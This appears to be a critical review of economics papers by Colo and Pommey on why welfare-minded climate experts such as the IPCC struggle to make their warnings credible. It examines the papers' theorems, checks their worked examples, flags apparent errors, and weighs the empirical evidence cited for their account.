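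The correction affects much of the paper's welfare claim. In every case covered by Theorem 2, N is at least β, so the truth never makes people better off. The same is true of any large public unless β is very large. With 200 countries, β would have to be above 200, which means that doubling a country's emissions would multiply the damage it caused by a number with 61 digits. The second tragedy occurs in the model only for small groups facing steeply rising damage. The two theorems do not depend on the faulty proof.

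This is a poor argument for keeping climate science quiet. The comparison assumes that people use what they learn only to choose their own emissions. The truth could be far more valuable if it also persuaded them to support a carbon tax, which would make each polluter pay for the harm to others. The calculation also depends on the payoff formula Colo chose.

Colo notes in the 2021 paper that more information does not always raise welfare when people contribute to a public good or a public bad. He nevertheless kept the subtitle in the January 2022 revision and in the GPI version. By 2026 the subtitle had changed to "The Hidden Face of the Tragedy of the Commons", and Colo and Pommey were giving examples in which credible information makes people worse off.

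## How did the 2026 paper change the argument?

In *Communication Failure*, Colo and Pommey keep the central idea of "Cassandra's Curse", that people discount an expert's warnings because she cares about everyone's welfare and so has a reason to exaggerate. They prove it for many more cases than the 2021 model, which used one formula in which the damage from a person's emissions depended only on how much that person emitted. The new model allows many formulas, including some in which the damage from one person's emissions rises with everyone else's. They also consider people who suffer unequally, experts who take sides, and experts who can commit in advance to honesty.

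### When warnings fail

In the new model, the harm to each person is a shared damage, which depends on everyone's emissions, multiplied by a factor φ(ω), which rises with the severity ω. As before, severity lies between a and b, and only the expert knows it. By Theorem 1, no message can change what n people believe if

average of φ(ω) under the prior ≤ n × φ(a)

Communication fails when the average expected harm to one person is at most n times the lowest possible harm to one person, for any given level of emissions.

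The reasoning is the same as in 2021. If the expert sent an alarming message in all but the mildest states, people who heard it would expect roughly the average harm. If that average is below n times φ(a), they would worry less than the expert wants even in the mildest states, so she would send the message in those states too.

If harm is proportional to ω and every severity is equally likely, the condition becomes (a + b)/2 ≤ na. This is the 2021 threshold again, so with severities from 1 to 9, five people are still enough for communication to fail.

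Theorem 1 needs two assumptions, which ensure that the problem also arises at every higher cut-off. The first is that, under the prior, the higher the level that severity is known to exceed, the more likely severity is to lie only just above that level. The second is that harm's percentage growth rate does not increase as severity rises.

The first assumption excludes some beliefs about rare disasters, which were the original subject of "Cassandra's Curse". Suppose two people think severity has a 95% chance of being close to 1 and a 5% chance of being close to 9. The average is about 1.4, which is less than twice the minimum, so the condition holds. But if they believed an alarming message, their expectation would rise to about 9, which could easily be more than the expert wants. Theorem 1 therefore does not rule out communication in this case.

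Colo and Pommey's Theorem 2 needs neither assumption, but it requires a larger group. Communication fails under any prior if the group size n is at least φ(b)/φ(a), which is b/a when harm is proportional to severity. With severities from 1 to 9, the threshold is nine people instead of five. In a group this large, even people certain of the worst state would worry less than the expert would want them to if the state were the mildest.

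The 2026 paper leaves open whether a group too large for communication always stays too large when one more person joins, but it shows that the highest possible cut-off falls as the group grows. In the example, the cut-off must be below 3 for two people, 1.8 for three and about 1.3 for four. So even with two people, the expert cannot distinguish a severity of 4 from one of 9.

In one passage, Colo and Pommey write that more pessimistic priors undermine the expert's credibility, but their Corollary 1 correctly implies the opposite. If severities run from 1 to 9, under Theorem 1 three people are enough for failure when people expect 3 on average, but seven are needed when they expect 7.

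### Does the result cover climate change?

Colo and Pommey describe uncertainty about the effects of climate change as small, which would make communication harder. Whether the uncertainty is small is debatable. Vosooghi and Caparrós (2022), in *Information disclosure and dynamic climate agreements*, cite a survey in which estimates of the social cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide range from $13.36 to $2,386.91, with a mean of $54.70.

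If these figures represent what people believe, the highest possible harm is about 179 times the lowest. The general public numbers in the billions, far more than 179, so communication with it fails even under Theorem 2.

The result for governments is less clear. The mean is about four times the minimum, so five equally exposed countries would be enough under Theorem 1. But a few very high estimates pull the mean up, so the assumption about the prior may not hold.

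Theorem 2 also covers people who suffer unequally, by comparing φ(b)/φ(a) with the group's total exposure divided by that of its most exposed member. With the figures above, the theorem applies only if no country bears more than 1/179 of the world's harm. India has more than a sixth of the world's population, so it almost certainly bears more than that. The two theorems therefore do not settle whether the IPCC can inform governments.

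Colo and Pommey still assume that everyone gains equally from emissions, so they have not proved Colo's 2021 conjecture about people who gain unequally.

### Why it matters whose side the expert is on

Colo and Pommey next divide people into two groups of equal size, one of which suffers more from the damage. They compare the utilitarian expert with two experts who each care about only one group: a "Rawlsian" expert who cares about the more exposed group, and an "anti-Rawlsian" expert who cares about the less exposed one. The names refer to the philosopher John Rawls, who judged institutions by how they treat the worst-off.

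The Rawlsian is the most credible, followed by the utilitarian and then the anti-Rawlsian. If an anti-Rawlsian can credibly send two different messages, so can a utilitarian, and if a utilitarian can, so can a Rawlsian.

The people who suffer most also respond most to a warning, so they bear most of the cost of cutting emissions. An expert who sides with them does not want to frighten them into cutting too much. An expert who sides with the others has more reason to exaggerate, because that expert benefits from the cuts without counting their cost.

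The difference can be large. Suppose each group has two people, and the more exposed suffer four times as much as the others. In Colo and Pommey's example, as long as everyone still emits something, the Rawlsian would like people to act as if severity were 2.5 times its true value. The figure is about 2.9 for the utilitarian and 10 for the anti-Rawlsian. If everyone suffered equally, it would be 4 for all three.

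Colo and Pommey apply this to the IPCC. The Global South is more exposed to climate change, but they argue that the panel's composition more closely matches an expert aligned with the Global North. They suggest that this has made its warnings less credible, and that a panel focused on the most exposed countries would communicate better.

This inference is weak. The ranking comes from a model with two equal groups and one particular payoff formula. It also concerns what experts want, which their nationality may not reveal, since an author from Norway may care most about Bangladesh. Nationality may still matter. Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* that shared nationality between authors and governments can bias IPCC reports. But that would be a bias towards particular governments, not towards all the less exposed countries.

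### Credible information and beneficial information

An expert may fail to inform people even when the information would help them. To study whether disclosure helps separately from whether the expert is credible, Colo and Pommey use *Bayesian persuasion*, a model in which the sender commits in advance to a rule for disclosing information. For example, before it knows any test results, a food agency might commit to publishing all of them. This commitment removes doubt about the agency's credibility.

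In their example, each person's payoff is

e − e²/2 − (γω/2) × (total emissions)²

where γ measures how exposed each person is. Theorem 3 states that for more than two people, no disclosure rule can benefit the utilitarian expert if

γ ≥ (2n − 1)/(an(n − 2))

If γ and a are both 1, this is true of any group of four or more. The right-hand side approaches zero as n grows, so a large enough group gains nothing from disclosure, however exposed its members are. As in the 2021 model, information raises average emissions, and in a large group the harm from the extra emissions outweighs the benefit of being informed. This is another reason to doubt the 2021 claim that silence is a "second tragedy" for large publics.

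Colo and Pommey then give two numerical examples in which one group suffers nine times as much as the other. Severity ranges from 0.5 to 3 in the first and from 0.3 to 3 in the second, where people are also more exposed overall. The table gives their results.

| People | First: credible? | First: beneficial? | Second: credible? | Second: beneficial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
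| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | No | No | No | No |

The first example, with four people, is meant to show that useful information can fail to reach people. A simpler case supports the same point, with four equally exposed people, a γ of 0.25, and severities from 1 to 3, all equally likely. Theorem 1 rules out any credible message in this case, but the average payoff would be −0.159 if people knew the truth and −0.167 if they acted on their prior.

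The second example is meant to show the reverse, that credible information can do harm, but it appears to be mistaken. By Colo and Pommey's formulas, four people who knew that severity was 0.3 would emit 0.25 each on average. The expert would prefer about 0.12, and she prefers whichever response is closer to that. Even a message so alarming that emissions fell to zero would be closer than 0.25, so she always prefers the alarming message in the mildest state. The same is true at every higher severity, so no cut-off can exist. (The formulas also give negative emissions for the more exposed group, which the model does not allow. Setting these to zero doesn't rescue the example.)

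In the 2021 model, too, messages can be credible only when N is below β, which is exactly when information makes people better off. So neither model contains a clear case in which an expert can inform people only by making them worse off.

This affects Colo and Pommey's conclusion about scientific deontology, the professional duty to report what one knows. They think this duty matters when scientists must choose between an equilibrium that informs people and one that is better for welfare, but they have not shown that this choice arises.

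Their other point about deontology is sounder. An expert who cares about both accuracy and welfare still has some reason to distort the truth a little, so people cannot assume her exact words are true. But an expert who cares a great deal about accuracy might still convey a lot of information.

### What should experts do?

Colo and Pommey give four pieces of practical advice, the first of which is to address small groups of political decision-makers instead of the general public. This works only if a few decision-makers control most of the emissions and take most of the harm into account, because n is the number of people whose choices cause the harm, not the number the expert addresses. An expert who briefs the ministers of four small countries gains no credibility, since each country still bears only a tiny share of the damage from its own emissions.

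Their second suggestion, that polluters form coalitions and compensate each other, would bring that about. If 200 equally exposed countries formed four blocs, and each bloc counted the harm to all its members, n would fall from 200 to 4. But the need to get countries to join could give the expert a new reason to exaggerate. In the model in *Information manipulation and climate agreements*, overstating the damage leads more countries to join a treaty. This raises global welfare after the fact, but the effect on welfare is ambiguous beforehand.

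The third is to acknowledge how uncertain the future climate is. In the model, a wider range of possible severities makes communication easier, but only if people already believe in that range. An expert who wants people to worry more also has a reason to exaggerate the worst case, so people may not believe her when she describes it.

The last is to draw attention to the harm that individuals will face, especially from climate tipping points. This helps if harm rises faster than severity. If harm were proportional to the square of ω, with severities from 1 to 9, the threshold would rise from five people to 31. Making harm ten times greater at every severity would not change the threshold, because it multiplies both sides of the condition in Theorem 1 by ten. Again, people would have to know already how harm rises with severity, or learn it from someone they trust.

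### Does the evidence favour this explanation?

There are other explanations for why people ignore experts. They may not be paying attention, or they may engage in motivated reasoning, which means believing what suits their interests or identity. Colo and Pommey offer three predictions that could distinguish their account:

- Communication should fail more easily when more people contribute to the harm.
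- People should discount the expert whatever their politics, even if they share her values.
- Credibility should depend more on whether people think the expert shares their interests than on whether they think she is competent.

To test the first, they suggest comparing trust in experts on global climate policy with trust in experts on local pollution. This would probably not work, because a town of 10,000 people is already far above most of the thresholds in the model. Topics also differ in other ways. *There is not one public*, a paper on how Americans judge scientists' credibility, describes earlier research in which the link between perceived competence and support for research varied by topic, including climate change and nuclear energy. A laboratory experiment with groups of two to ten people would be a better test.

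For the third prediction, Colo and Pommey cite the political scientist Arthur Lupia. They report that in his experiments, perceived common interests and perceived expertise predicted whom people believed, and party identity did not improve the prediction. This supports the idea that interests matter, but it does not rule out inattention. The article they cite, Lupia's *Communicating science in politicized environments* (2013), gives limited attention as one of two main reasons why people ignore science. The other is that politicised settings change how people choose whom to believe.

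They also cite Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) as evidence that perceived interests matter more than perceived competence. Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen, who co-leads Colo's project at Bern, co-wrote that study. But the study examined whether people support a carbon tax more when they learn how much of the money they get back. It did not compare trust in experts' motives with trust in their competence.

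If anything, the results favour the rival explanations. Switzerland had been paying rebates for over ten years, yet 85% of 1,050 residents did not know they received one as a discount on their health insurance bill. When Mildenberger and colleagues told people the size of their own rebate, support for the existing tax rose modestly in Switzerland but did not change in Canada. Canadians who saw the true figure became more likely to think they lost money overall, although most households gained. This shift occurred mainly among supporters of the Conservative Party, which opposed the tax. The researchers concluded that people's views of the rebates depended more on partisan identity than on informed assessments of their economic interest.

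### What if people can check the expert?

In the model, the expert speaks once and nobody can verify what she says. Colo and Pommey accept that reputation might make real experts more credible. They cite a 2021 study of COVID-19 vaccines by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues, whose title reports that openness about negative features "decreases acceptance but increases trust". An expert who expects to need that trust later has a reason to be honest now, but a model with a single message cannot capture this.

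Consulting several experts might also make them more honest. In some models, experts who speak simultaneously reveal everything they know, while in others, experts who speak in turn reveal only part of it. Colo and Pommey reply that their model applies when experts coordinate, as in the IPCC. It is less clear that the IPCC acts like a single utilitarian. In *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, Bayer and Crippa (2025) use governments' written comments on a draft IPCC summary to study how national interests lead governments to seek influence over it.

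Vosooghi and Caparrós pose the most direct challenge. In their model, the IPCC can stay silent but cannot lie, because others can check its claims. If countries know that it is fully informed, it has to reveal everything. If it stayed silent whenever the harm was low, countries would take silence as good news and cut their emissions less. The IPCC would then do better to speak up in the worst of those cases, so countries would take silence as even better news, and so on until it had nothing left to hide.

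If the IPCC might not know how large the harm is, its silence is harder to interpret, so the IPCC can withhold some good news. Suppose the harm is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. An IPCC that learns the truth half the time stays silent when the harm is below about 0.41. If it learns the truth 90% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.24.

Colo and Pommey attribute the IPCC's openness in Vosooghi and Caparrós's model partly to its ability to commit to a disclosure rule, but the main model relies on verification alone. Vosooghi and Caparrós add commitment only in an extension, where full disclosure is one of several equally good strategies and the IPCC never gains from communicating.

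The better model depends on the audience. Governments have scientists who can check whether an IPCC report represents the published research fairly, so it is reasonable to assume verification for them, but most citizens cannot check. Colo and Pommey argue that their own assumption may have been realistic in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the evidence came from computer models and ancient ice and the public could not yet see the effects of warming.
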